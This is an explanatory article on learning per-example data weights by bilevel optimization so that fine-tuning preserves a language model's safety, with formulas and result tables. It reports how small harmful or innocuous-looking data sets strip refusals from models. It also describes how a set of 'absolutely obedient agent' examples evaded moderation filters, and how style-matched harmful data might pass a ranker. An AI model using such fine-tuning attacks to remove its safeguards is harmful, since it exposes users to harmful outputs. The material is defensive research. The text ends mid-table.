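# Learning data weights by bilevel optimization to keep language models safe during fine-tuning

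## What is safety-preserving fine-tuning, and where do learned data weights come in?

Safety-preserving fine-tuning means training a language model further on new data while keeping its existing safety behaviour. Companies and researchers fine-tune models to teach them a specialist subject, a house style or a particular task such as writing database queries. This training often makes a model more likely to answer harmful requests, even when the new data contain nothing harmful. One family of remedies gives each training example a weight, learned based on how training on that example changes the model's performance on a trusted collection of safe answers. Researchers call this approach bilevel optimization because it puts one optimization problem inside another.

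### Fine-tuning and its loss

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model pairs of a prompt $x$ and a target response $y$ and adjusts the model's parameters so that the target becomes more probable. Write $z=(x,y)$ for one such pair, $\theta$ for the parameters that training may change, and $T$ for the number of tokens in the response. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, the work that brought learned example weights to this problem, use the loss

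$$\ell(\theta; z) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log p_\theta\big(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}\big).$$

Each term is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. It is zero when that probability is one and grows as the probability falls. Dividing by $T$ turns the sum into an average. A model that gives every token of a response a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69, whether the response has ten tokens or a thousand. Without the division, long responses would have larger losses just because they have more terms, which would distort any method that compares the losses of different examples.

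Retraining all the parameters of a large model is expensive, so many practitioners use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix $W$, adds to it a product $BA$ of two thin matrices, and trains only $B$ and $A$. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin matrices have rank 32, $B$ and $A$ together hold 262,144 numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in $W$. In the formula above, $\theta$ can stand for all the model's parameters or only those in the thin matrices.

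### How fine-tuning erodes safety

Before releasing a chat model, developers train it to answer ordinary requests and decline harmful ones. They use supervised examples of refusals, reinforcement learning from human feedback (which rewards the kinds of response people prefer), or direct training on pairs of better and worse responses. A common measure of how well the model declines harmful requests is the attack success rate, the percentage of malicious test instructions that it does not decline.

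Zhang, He and colleagues (*Safety at One Shot*, 2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on SQL Create, a harmless data set that teaches a model to write database queries. The attack success rate rose from 0 to 12.4%. The query task score rose from 97.5 to 100, and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hardly changed (86.45 to 86.40). A customer who checked only those two scores would have thought the fine-tuning had succeeded. The researchers repeated the experiment on smaller open models with three harmless data sets, and then with 100 harmful examples mixed into the SQL data.

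| Attack success rate (%) | Before | After SQL queries | After school maths | After dialogue summaries | After SQL queries plus 100 harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 18.5 | 7.6 | 30.9 | 96.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6 | 34.5 | 29.4 | 45.2 | 98.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1 | 27.0 | 14.5 | 33.9 | 99.4 |

The harmless data sets differ considerably in their effects. Maths does the least damage to all three models, and summaries do the most. A hundred harmful examples are enough to remove nearly all refusals.

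Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported this finding in 2023 in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, which tested GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. They measured the share of 330 harmful instructions for which a GPT-4 judge gave the model's answer the worst of five harmfulness scores, a stricter measure than attack success. Fine-tuning on ten explicitly harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, raised that share from 1.8% to 88.8%. One pass over Alpaca, a popular and harmless set of general instructions, raised it from 5.5% to 31.8%. They suggested that the increase after harmless training may come from forgetting of the earlier training and from a tension between being helpful and being harmless.

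The damage harmless data can do to a model's safety depends heavily on the training method. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100 Alpaca examples. Training all parameters raised the attack success rate from 6.2% to 75.4%, whereas with LoRA it was only 2.4%. They think LoRA protects the model because it confines the update to a few directions, which limits how much it can disturb the directions that refusal depends on. This protection weakened with more data. With 5,000 examples, LoRA's attack success rate reached 44.8% on Llama, though only 9.1% on Qwen2.5-7B. Guo and colleagues also found that ten safety examples could undo the damage from 100 harmless ones. They argue that the fine-tuned model can still recognise a harmful request, but that training has disrupted the late step that turns recognition into refusal.

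Some harmless examples damage a model's safety far more than others. *What's in Your "Safe" Data?* searched for harmless examples that resemble harmful ones in the model's internal representations or in their gradients (a gradient is the direction in which training on an example pushes the parameters). After training on 100 of these, a model complied with more than 70% of harmful requests, compared with less than 20% after training on randomly chosen data. Many of the damaging examples were lists, bullet points or maths questions. A reviewer would be unlikely to remove a bulleted list as unsafe, so this is a fairly direct argument for judging an example by how training on it changes the model.

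Choosing among harmless examples has limits, though. Guo and colleagues reversed He's idea by training on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful data. Attack success was 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples and 6.2% for the original model. When another published selection rule was applied to a model with extra safety training, the supposedly safer examples did worse than random ones (70.6% against 63.4%). Both rules score examples by a fixed formula, and the tests trained all parameters, so the results do not settle what learned weights can do. They do suggest that fine-tuning itself causes some of the loss of safety, whatever data is chosen.

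### The provider's problem

The problem is most serious for a company that sells fine-tuning as a service. A customer uploads data, and the provider trains the model and serves it. The provider did not write the data and cannot read every example, but it is responsible for what the model does. It usually has trusted data left over from safety training. The customer's examples, some of which may be harmful, are called the candidate set, and the trusted examples are called the safe set.

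Fine-tuning data can be unsafe even when nobody intends harm. In *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade 100,000 medical question-and-answer pairs from a widely used public collection. Only 27.68% of the answers counted as relatively safe for patients. Having clinicians check every pair in a collection that large is rarely practical.

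A fixed filter that removes harmful examples before training is the obvious response, but it misses some of the data that makes models unsafe. Qi and colleagues ran three moderation tools over their 100 harmful examples, and the tools flagged between 4 and 17% of the instructions and between 17 and 27% of the answers. A better classifier fixes much of this, since GPT-4 acting as judge flagged all 100. But neither GPT-4 nor the tools flagged any of ten further examples, which contained no toxic content and trained the model to think of itself as an "absolutely obedient agent". Fine-tuning on those ten raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 0 to 87.3%. A content filter would also find nothing to remove from Alpaca.

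A provider can also keep the customer's data unchanged and add safe data, typically harmful requests paired with refusals. This partly works. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 such examples with their 100 harmful ones, the harmfulness rate fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, compared with 1.8% for the original model. With Alpaca, 250 safe examples lowered the rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, and 1,000 did no better (22.1%). Adding safe data at a fixed ratio, called direct mixing, takes little extra work and remains the main competitor to more elaborate methods.

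Learning a weight for each example is the more elaborate option. In *DataFlex*, a software framework for training on adjustable data, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from selecting a subset of examples and from setting the proportions of whole data sources. Reweighting leaves the data set unchanged but adjusts how strongly each example influences the model. The distinction between reweighting and selection is less clear in the safety work, because SEAL learns weights first and then uses them to select examples.

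### The two-level problem

Suppose the candidate set has $N$ examples $c_1,\dots,c_N$ and the safe set has $M$ examples $s_1,\dots,s_M$. Let $\omega$ be a list of $N$ adjustable numbers, one per candidate example, and let $\sigma_j(\omega)$ be the weight they produce for example $j$. The problem uses two losses, a plain average over the safe set and a weighted one over the candidate set:

$$L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\ell(\theta; s_i),
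\qquad
L_{\text{cand}}(\theta,\omega)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sigma_j(\omega)\,\ell(\theta; c_j).$$

In these terms Shen and colleagues pose the problem as

$$\min_{\omega}\ L_{\text{safe}}\big(\theta^*(\omega)\big)
\quad\text{subject to}\quad
\theta^*(\omega)=\arg\min_{\theta}\ L_{\text{cand}}(\theta,\omega).$$

The right-hand part is the inner loop, or lower level, which holds the weights fixed and trains the model on the weighted candidate set. The resulting model, $\theta^*(\omega)$, therefore depends on the weights. The left-hand part is the outer objective, or upper level, which measures that model's average loss on the safe set. Minimizing this loss favors weights for which the trained model still assigns high probability to the safe answers. SEAL then sorts the candidate examples by their learned weights, keeps a top fraction, and fine-tunes the safety-trained model on those examples.

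Suppose a toy model has a single parameter $\theta$, and the candidate set contains two examples with losses $(\theta-1)^2$ and $(\theta+1)^2$. If their weights are $w$ and $1-w$, the inner loop ends at $\theta^*=2w-1$. If the safe set is one example with loss $(\theta-0.5)^2$, the outer objective becomes $(2w-1.5)^2$, which reaches zero at $w=0.75$. The second example therefore keeps a quarter of the weight, even though training on it alone would leave the model at $\theta=-1$, far from the safe value of $0.5$. Its proper weight depends on what else is in the candidate set, which a filter that scores examples one at a time cannot take into account.

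The toy case also shows why the safe set must stay out of the candidate set. If the safe example is added to the candidates and given all the weight, the inner loop ends at $\theta^*=0.5$ and the safe loss is zero, whatever the other two examples contain. Similarly, if a full-size candidate set includes a copy of every safe example, then with equal weight on the copies and none on the rest, the inner loop trains on the safe set itself, and no other weights can give a lower safe loss. The ranker would have learned to pick out the copies, and its ordering of the customer's data would mean little. Shi and colleagues prevent this by building their safe and candidate sets from different questions, so that even a reworded answer to the same question cannot appear in both.

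Solving the problem exactly would require a complete fine-tuning run for every trial setting of the weights. Because there are tens of thousands of weights, practical methods have to approximate the solution.

### Where the idea came from

Learned example weights were first used in image classification, to handle wrong labels. Older methods computed an example's weight from its loss, using fixed rules that contradicted one another. Some gave high-loss examples less weight because their labels might be wrong, while others gave them more because they might belong to neglected, rare classes. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018) argued in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* that when a data set has both problems, the two cases can't be told apart without a small clean set to define what is right. They posed the same two-level problem as SEAL, with clean images in place of safe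 answers. To avoid nested training runs, they looked only one step ahead, giving an example weight at each training step if a small gradient step on it would lower the loss on the clean images.

In one test, they changed 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, to a single wrong class. Ordinary training reached 59.5% accuracy, and learned weights reached 86.7% using ten clean images per class. Most of that gain did not need weights, since ordinary training that stopped early and then continued on the same clean images reached 85.2%. When the wrong labels were spread evenly across all classes, random weights reached 86.1% and learned weights 86.9%. The margin was wider on the harder CIFAR-100, where learned weights reached 59.3% and the best rival with access to the clean images reached 55.8%. Both comparisons apply to the safety setting, where a fair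 test has to measure what the trusted data would achieve without a ranker and what random selection would achieve.

Ren and colleagues assumed that the training set contained the clean set. This overlap spoils a ranker, but it did less harm in their case because they recomputed the weights for each small batch and wanted a good final classifier rather than a lasting ranking of the data.

A year later, *Meta-Weight-Net* (Shu, Xie and colleagues, 2019) replaced the separate weights with a function. This function is a small network, with one hidden layer of 100 units, that takes an example's loss and returns a weight between 0 and 1. The network is trained using the clean set. Its update raises an example's weight when the example's gradient points the same way as the average gradient of the clean examples, and lowers it when the two point in opposing directions.

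In 2024, SEAL applied the two-level problem to language models, with one free number per example and an algorithm that avoids the second derivatives used by earlier methods. Learned weights did better than random selection in most of its comparisons. For Ren and colleagues, the clean images and the final test measured the same skill, so weights that lowered the outer objective could be expected to help with the task as well. SEAL's outer objective instead uses the provider's safe set, which represents safety, and the customer's task enters only through the inner loop. Weights that score very well on the outer objective may therefore discard examples that the customer needed.

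## What does the outer objective measure, and on which data?

The examples a ranker discards depend on how the outer objective measures safety and on which data it uses. Shen and colleagues use the model's loss on trusted answers, and Shi and colleagues apply the same loss to medicine in a method called S-BDS (Scalable Bilevel Data Selection). In *Bilevel Data Curation for LLM Fine-tuning*, Xiao, Xuan and colleagues (2025) also try human preference data. Zhang and colleagues compare the model with two reference models, one for safety and one for the task, instead of using trusted answers.

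| Work | Outer objective | Data for the outer objective | Examples that receive weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Loss on trusted answers | 112,000 general instruction examples | 90,000 general instruction examples and 22,000 red-teaming dialogues |
| Shi and colleagues | Loss on trusted answers | 25,000 medical answers, rewritten by a model and reviewed by clinicians | 20,000 rewritten answers without review and 5,000 high-risk originals |
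| Xiao and colleagues | Supervised or preference-based loss | General instruction examples, or pairs of better and worse replies | The same mixture as in SEAL |
| Zhang and colleagues | Divergence from two reference models | Harmful prompts and task prompts | 256 refusals |

### What a likelihood loss rewards

SEAL and S-BDS look for weights that minimize $L_{\text{safe}}$, the average loss on the safe set. The loss falls when the fine-tuned model gives a higher probability to the exact words of the trusted answers. Its main advantage is that it changes smoothly with the parameters, so an optimizer can follow its gradient. A refusal rate doesn't change smoothly, because it is calculated by generating replies and judging each one, and a tiny change in the parameters usually alters none of the judgments.

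The loss can improve while the refusal rate gets worse. Suppose a trusted answer is a refusal of 50 tokens, and fine-tuning lowers the probability of its first token from 0.9 to 0.1. Averaged over 50 tokens, this adds only about 0.044 to the loss. If each of the other 49 tokens becomes 5% more probable, the loss falls overall, although the model now begins with that first token in about one attempt in ten instead of nine. The loss also scores each later token given the preceding tokens of the trusted answer, so it doesn't measure how the model continues from its own first words. Conversely, a model that refuses just as reliably but in different words will have a higher loss.

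How closely the loss tracks safety therefore depends on the answers in the safe set. To build theirs, Shi and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite doctors' answers from a consultation website to reduce five kinds of risk: dangerous advice, overconfident diagnosis, unlicensed practice, misinformation and bias. Five licensed clinicians then checked all 25,000 answers in three rounds, without seeing the model's harm scores. They sent failures back for another rewrite and corrected by hand any that still fell short. The answers were meant to give cautious help rather than refuse outright. In one published example, a student with a stiff jaw and shortness of breath feared tetanus. The original reply gave a vaccination schedule, while the rewritten one corrects a misconception about infection and recommends immediate emergency care. A low loss on such answers reflects medical competence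 as well as safety.

This objective has no term for the customer's task, so it can favour weights that discard examples the customer needs. The problem is less visible in the published experiments because their safe sets resemble the task. S-BDS uses medical answers for both the safe set and the task. SEAL takes its safe set from SlimOrca, a general instruction collection, and also tests task performance on SlimOrca. If a provider's safe set contained refusals and its customer wanted database queries, the safe set would not help keep the examples the customer needs.

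### Does the ranker detect harm or source?

In Shen and colleagues' main experiment, the safe set consists of 112,000 SlimOrca examples held out from the candidate set. SlimOrca pairs exam-like tasks, such as reading comprehension and labelling the sentiment of a tweet, with answers written by GPT-4. These are ordinary instructions rather than refusals, although Shen and colleagues describe the safe set as alignment data that a model's owner would already hold. The candidate set also has 112,000 examples, 90,000 of them from SlimOrca. The other 22,000 are potentially unsafe exchanges from Anthropic's red-teaming data, in which people tried to provoke an assistant into harmful replies.

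An example's source therefore almost always indicates whether it is harmful. Training on a conversational red-teaming reply shifts the model's style, which can raise its loss on SlimOrca's orderly explanations, and the ranker can lower the example's weight for that reason alone. The harmful content may hardly affect the loss, because learning to answer a dangerous question need not make a model worse at ordinary tasks such as comparing the elevations of two villages.

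A definition from Xiao and colleagues makes the difficulty more precise. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of models with the lowest possible outer loss. A candidate example is useful if one of these models can also fit it perfectly:

$$\mathcal{U}=\{\,j : \ell(\theta;c_j)=0 \text{ for some } \theta\in\mathcal{S}\,\}.$$

Under idealised assumptions, the best weights provably fall entirely on useful examples. But the proof's definition of useful can include a harmful example, because a large enough model could answer every SlimOrca question correctly and still comply with a dangerous request. The prompts are different, so the answers do not conflict. Real fine-tuning stops well short of a perfect fit, so conflicts arise through generalization. Learning to comply with one dangerous request makes a model more likely to comply with others. The loss on a safe set of refusals can measure this change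 directly, whereas the loss on a safe set of reading-comprehension answers can reflect it only through side effects.

A ranker that only recognised each example's source could also do well in this experiment. SEAL keeps the top 80% of candidates, or 89,600 examples, and 90,000 of the candidates came from SlimOrca. A ranker that placed every SlimOrca example above every red-teaming dialogue would therefore remove all the red-teaming data and only 400 SlimOrca examples. The fine-tuned model would probably be safer than one trained on all the candidates, even though the ranker had not measured harm.

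Shen and colleagues print a few of the ranked examples, including the bottom three from each of two experiments. These six give mixed evidence on whether the ranking sorts data by source or by harm, and they are too few to settle the question. With Llama 3, one of the bottom three is a reply that encourages someone to train a dog to attack people. The other two are harmless SlimOrca items. One is a correct answer that calls the user "sweetie", and the other is a plain sentence placing an association's headquarters in Brussels. Neither sorting by source nor sorting by harm would put these two at the bottom. With Merlinite-7B, another safety-trained model, all three bottom examples appear to come from red-teaming, yet none of the replies is dangerous. One partly criticises a user who enjoys hurting farm animals.

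Comparing SEAL with DSIR (data selection via importance resampling) partly tests whether SEAL only detects which source an example came from. DSIR favours candidates whose words and short phrases are typical of the safe set, so it does little more than detect the source. SEAL had higher win rates than DSIR on both safety tests with all three models fine-tuned on this mixture, so it probably does more than match vocabulary. This doesn't show that SEAL responds to harm, because a language model's loss also reflects tone and format, which word counts largely miss.

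To test whether the ranker responds to harm or only to source, researchers could add harmful candidates rewritten in SlimOrca's style and harmless candidates in the conversational style of the red-teaming data. They could then count how often the ranker places a harmless example above a harmful one from the same source. This should happen well over half the time in both sources if the ranker responds to harm, but no more often than chance if it responds only to source. Selecting the same fraction of data with a simple classifier that guesses the source would give a useful baseline for the safety of the fine-tuned models.

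S-BDS takes all its data from one website, which removes the difference in source but introduces one in authorship. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the safe answers and 20,000 of the candidates under the same instructions, while the 5,000 high-risk candidates are original replies. The published originals are easy to recognise from their stock greetings, garbled drug names and broken grammar. Shi and colleagues also keep 80% of the candidates, which is 20,000, the same as the number rewritten. They hid the harm scores from the ranker but do not report how many high-risk answers it kept, and even that count could not show whether the ranker was responding to harm or to writing style.

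The same collection could supply a better test, because about 27,700 of its original answers have low harm scores. If a ranker placed these above the high-risk originals, authorship could not explain the result. Researchers could also test the ranker on high-risk answers after a model has corrected their grammar but left the dangerous advice in place. If a provider's ranker responds to style, it would let through harmful examples that an attacker wrote in the approved style and discard harmless customer data written in an unfamiliar one.

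### Preferred and rejected replies

Xiao and colleagues used SEAL's candidate mixture with two different outer data sets. One is BlueOrca, the safe SlimOrca data from SEAL's experiments. The other is a version of Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection ("helpful and harmless"), which gives two replies to each prompt and records which one a person preferred. The preferred reply may still be unsafe, since it is only the better of the two, and the person may have preferred it for its helpfulness. But the pairs also include examples of what the model should avoid, which a set of trusted answers lacks.

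Whether the outer objective uses that information depends on the loss. If it only measures the likelihood of the preferred replies, it ignores the rejected ones. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafail Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares the two replies with the loss

$$\ell_{\text{pair}}(\theta)=-\log\operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

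Here $y^+$ is the preferred reply, $y^-$ is the rejected one, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a fixed reference model, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The loss falls when training raises the probability of $y^+$ relative to that of $y^-$.

Xiao and colleagues say they use a supervised or "rule-based RL" loss, depending on the data, but they do not give the formula for the loss on the preference set. The values they report for that loss range from 0.43 to 0.82. A pairwise loss equals 0.69 when the model is still identical to the reference model, so the reported values are consistent with a pairwise loss but do not prove that they used one.

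The choice of loss also affects how far the ranker might sort examples by source rather than by harm. HH-RLHF and the red-teaming data both come from Anthropic and record conversations with its assistants. With a plain likelihood loss, a ranker that responded to source would tend to favour the red-teaming dialogues over SlimOrca, the reverse of SEAL's case. With a pairwise loss, any style that the two replies share would largely cancel out. A count of the red-teaming dialogues among the top-ranked examples would have been informative, but Xiao and colleagues report only losses and general question-answering scores for the safety experiment, with no refusal or attack success rate.

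### Putting the task into the outer objective

Zhang and colleagues give task performance its own term in the outer objective. They begin with a model $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ that has already lost its safety, after someone fine-tuned the original safety-trained model $\theta_0$ on a mixture of task data and harmful data. The examples they weigh are refusals, and the aim is to choose which refusals to train on next. Each weight $w_j$ is either 0 or 1, and exactly $m$ of them are 1. The inner loop starts from $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ and trains on the chosen refusals, which produces the repaired model $\theta(w)$. The outer loop minimizes

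$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{harm}}\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\theta(w)}(\cdot\mid x)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{task}}\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\theta_{\text{ft}}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\theta(w)}(\cdot\mid x)\big)+\lambda\|w\|_2^2 .$$

$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probability distributions $p$ and $q$. It is zero when they are identical and grows as $q$ gives less probability to text that $p$ makes likely. The average over harmful prompts is small when the repaired model replies like the original model, and the average over task prompts is small when it replies like the fine-tuned model. A model that refused everything might do well on the harmful prompts but would do badly on the task prompts.

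These comparisons use the original model as the standard, so nobody has to write trusted answers. But if the original model complied with a harmful request, the objective favours compliance with that request too. The method also needs separate lists of harmful prompts and task prompts. The formula takes the harmful prompts from the fine-tuning data, so a provider who cannot tell which examples are harmful would have to use its own prompts instead.

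The last term doesn't affect which examples are chosen when exactly $m$ weights are 1 and the rest are 0, because the sum of the squared weights is then always $m$. Zhang and colleagues expect the term to encourage sparse weights if fractional values are allowed. But when the weights have a fixed total, a squared penalty is lowest when they are all equal.

### Repairing a model with one refusal

In the experiments, Zhang and colleagues selected a single refusal example from a pool of 256 harmful instructions with refusals generated by Llama 2 7B Chat. The instructions came mostly from Anthropic's red-teaming data, and none appeared in the safety tests. The selected example contains a question about how to bypass system security checks and a two-sentence refusal. The researchers then trained each damaged model on this example for ten passes.

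| Attack success rate (%) | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.5 | 23.6 | 12.1 |
| After 100 harmful examples | 95.5 | 98.5 | 98.8 |
| After 100 harmful examples, then one refusal | 0.0 | 16.4 | 10.0 |
| After 1,000 harmful examples | 99.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| After 1,000 harmful examples, then one refusal | 0.0 | 17.0 | 10.6 |

The repair worked about as well when the harmful examples were mixed with SQL data, and it lowered the query score by at most 0.2 points. It also worked when the harmful data included the same question about security checks, paired with a malicious answer. OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least ten examples, so the researchers used ten for GPT-4.1. After harmless SQL training, those ten examples lowered the model's attack success rate from 12.4% to 0 and its query score from 100 to 99.8.

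These effects are large, but they are weak evidence that the bilevel selection helps. The repaired models all refuse more often than the originals did, even though the safety term would be lowest if they matched the originals exactly. Much of the improvement probably comes from training on any refusal. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues damaged Llama 2 7B Chat with 100 harmful examples, which raised its attack success rate to 95.2%, and then tried repairing it with different refusals, one at a time. Refusals from 11 specific categories lowered the rate to between 0.6% (illegal activity) and 16.4% (malware), averaging 7.4%. Three generally worded refusals lowered it to between 0% and 0.3%. Simply picking a general refusal would have worked about as well as the selection algorithm, and the paper doesn't compare the algorithm with refusals drawn at random from the pool.

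An analysis of gradients suggests why the choice matters so little. The main directions of the gradient from one general refusal overlapped with those of the average gradient over the whole pool by 0.75 to 0.94 across four models, where 1 means complete overlap. Most refusals therefore seem to push the parameters in similar directions. Adding more refusals improved safety little and noticeably lowered task performance. None of the benchmarks specifically tests whether a repaired model also refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous.

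The method repairs a model but does not screen its training data, so the customer's harmful examples remain and would do the same damage to another model fine-tuned on that data. For a provider who only needs a safe model, repairing it with one refusal is a low-compute alternative to SEAL and S-BDS. But it does not show whether a ranker can find the harmful examples in a customer's data.

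## What form do the weights take, and what stops them collapsing?

A ranker turns its parameters $\omega$ into weights, and some weights would make the two-level problem pointless. If every weight is zero, the candidate loss $L_{\text{cand}}$ is zero for any model, so every model solves the inner loop, including one trained only on the safe set. In practice, an optimizer that started from the safety-trained model would receive no gradient and leave the model unchanged. Either way, the outer objective can be low even though the model has learned nothing from the customer's data. With negative weights, the inner loop could lower its loss without limit by making the target answers less and less probable.

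Weights collapsing to zero is a bigger problem here than in image classification. An image classifier that learns nothing has a high loss on the clean images, so the outer objective already discourages zero weights. Shu and colleagues could therefore let their network assign each example any weight between 0 and 1, with no fixed total. But a safety-trained model already refuses harmful requests, so its loss on a safe set of refusals may be lowest when it learns nothing from the customer's data. Something other than the outer objective has to make the inner loop train on that data.

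*Coresets via Bilevel Optimization for Continual Learning and Streaming* (2020) points out that multiplying all the weights, and any regularising term in the inner loss, by the same positive number leaves the inner solution unchanged. Only the ratios between weights matter, so a penalty on their sum would shrink them all together without removing any examples. The simplest way to prevent this is to fix their total.

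### The softmax form

Shen and colleagues suggest the softmax function, which gives example $i$ the share

$$p_i(\omega)=\frac{e^{\omega_i}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{\omega_k}}.$$

Each candidate example has one free parameter $\omega_i$. The shares are always positive and add up to 1, so they cannot all be zero.

If the shares are used as weights, each of 112,000 equally weighted candidates gets about 0.000009. Scaling the weights down this way does not change the exact solution of the inner loop, but practical algorithms combine the candidate loss with the safe-set loss in a single update, where the candidates would then have almost no effect. Shi and colleagues therefore multiply the shares by $N$. The resulting weights $\sigma_i=Np_i$ average 1, and equal weights reproduce ordinary fine-tuning. In the toy problem with two candidates, where the best shares were 0.75 and 0.25, the rescaled weights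 are 1.5 and 0.5, and the two parameters differ by $\log 3\approx1.10$.

The derivative of the rescaled weights is

$$\frac{\partial\sigma_i}{\partial\omega_k}=\sigma_i\left(\mathbf{1}[i=k]-\frac{\sigma_k}{N}\right),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[i=k]$ is 1 if $i$ and $k$ are the same example and 0 otherwise. For the plain softmax, $p$ replaces $\sigma$ and the division by $N$ disappears. Raising one parameter increases that example's weight and takes the same total from the others, in proportion to what each one has.

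Let $g_i$ be the derivative of the outer objective with respect to the weight $\sigma_i$. By the chain rule, its derivative with respect to the parameter $\omega_k$ is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}g_i\frac{\partial\sigma_i}{\partial\omega_k}=\sigma_k\,(g_k-\bar g),\qquad \bar g=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma_i g_i.$$

Gradient descent thus raises the parameters of examples that compare well with the weighted average and lowers the rest. The factor $\sigma_k$ makes each step proportional to the example's current weight. For the same difference $g_k-\bar g$, the parameter of an example with weight 0.001 moves a thousand times more slowly than that of an example with weight 1. If a few noisy early steps lower a good example's weight, it may take a very long time to recover. Optimizers such as Adam, which rescale the steps of each parameter separately, weaken this effect.

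### Groups, subsets and networks

The same softmax can assign weights to groups. In *ScaleBiO*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) learned one weight per data source and divided it equally among the source's examples. In a small test with GPT-2, they combined 1,000 clean instruction examples with 9,000 whose answers they replaced with a full stop. The outer objective used 1,000 clean examples, and the noisy source ended up with minimal weight. Each group weight is learned from thousands of examples, so it should be much less noisy than a weight for a single example. Pan and colleagues applied the method to models with up to 32 billion parameters.

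But a group weight cannot separate harmful from harmless examples within a source. If a customer uploads a single file, there is only one group, and its share is always 1. Shen and colleagues say that SEAL differs from *ScaleBiO* in sorting examples within one source. In SEAL's main candidate set, however, an example's source almost always indicates whether it is harmful, so two group weights might have achieved much of the same effect.

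Another option is to make each weight 0 or 1 and fix the number of ones at $K$, as Zhang and colleagues do when they choose one refusal from 256. Trying all 256 choices would be feasible, but the number of ways to keep 80% of 112,000 candidates has more than 24,000 digits. *Probabilistic Bilevel Coreset Selection* (Zhou, Pi and colleagues, 2022) makes the problem continuous by giving each example a probability of inclusion, with the probabilities adding up to at most $K$. The algorithm draws a subset, trains a model on it until the training loss settles, and measures the outer loss. It then lowers the probabilities of the examples it drew, by more when the outer loss was high, so that over many draws the examples in better subsets end up with higher probabilities. This needs no derivative through the training run, but every update requires a new run, which would take a great deal of compute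 for a large language model.

Binary weights have an advantage when the goal is to select a subset, because the $K$ chosen examples count equally. No small group can dominate, and the final fine-tuning also weights them equally. For safety, however, the constraint should require exactly $K$ examples, since a limit of "at most $K$" also permits the empty subset, which might score best on a safety objective.

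A network can also replace the list of free parameters. The one that Shu and colleagues used receives only an example's loss, so it gives a difficult harmless question and a harmful reply the same weight if their losses are equal. Newer networks take the text itself as input. In *DataRater*, Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 50 million parameters to score pretraining text, and applied a softmax to the scores within each batch. The outer objective was the loss on held-out text from the same collection. They trained one rater for each of three collections, then used each one to filter the data for new models of four sizes. Filtering improved 73 of 84 results. The raters gave low scores to text with scanning errors, wrong character encodings or long tables of numbers.

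*BLISS* (Hao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained its scoring network on a small random sample. A softmax over the full pretraining collection would have required too much computation during training, so *BLISS* approximated the denominator using a subset. It then scored the whole collection and kept the top 20%. A one-billion-parameter model trained on this selection matched the performance of the best earlier method 1.7 times faster.

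These networks can score examples that were not in their training data, whereas SEAL and S-BDS can rank only the candidates whose parameters they trained. A provider that uses free parameters must therefore train a new ranker for every new upload. Shen and colleagues call their ranker transferable, but they mean that a provider can train it with one model and use the ranking to fine-tune another on the same data.

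A provider could train a network once and reuse it for many customers. The initial training can take a lot of computation, though. Training a DataRater took about 58% of the computation needed to train a single one-billion-parameter language model. It is also unclear how well the approach would work for safety, since *DataRater* and *BLISS* both select pretraining data for general language ability. If the network learned to weight examples by source or style instead of harm, it would repeat the error on every later upload.

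### Measuring concentration

Fixing the total prevents empty weights, but it still allows a few examples to take almost everything. Shi and colleagues measure this concentration in three ways, all based on the shares $p_i=\sigma_i/N$. The top-$k$% mass is the combined share of the $k$% of examples with the largest weights. The other two are

$$H_{\text{norm}}=-\frac{1}{\log N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i\log p_i,\qquad \text{ESS}=\frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i^2}.$$

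Normalised entropy, $H_{\text{norm}}$, is 1 when all examples have equal shares of the weight and 0 when one example has all of it. Effective sample size, ESS, is the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same sum of squared shares.

Suppose four examples have shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The top 25% is one example, so the top 25% holds 70% of the mass. The entropy is about 0.94, and dividing by $\log 4\approx1.39$ gives a normalised entropy of 0.68. The squared shares add up to 0.52, so the effective sample size is $1/0.52\approx1.92$, or 48% of the four examples.

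Shi and colleagues trained both SEAL's ranker and their own on SEAL's main candidate set (the Orca mixture in the table). They also trained their own ranker on the medical candidates.

| Ranker, data and model | Top 1% mass | Top 5% mass | Top 20% mass | Normalised entropy | ESS as share of $N$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, for comparison | 1% | 5% | 20% | 1 | 100% |
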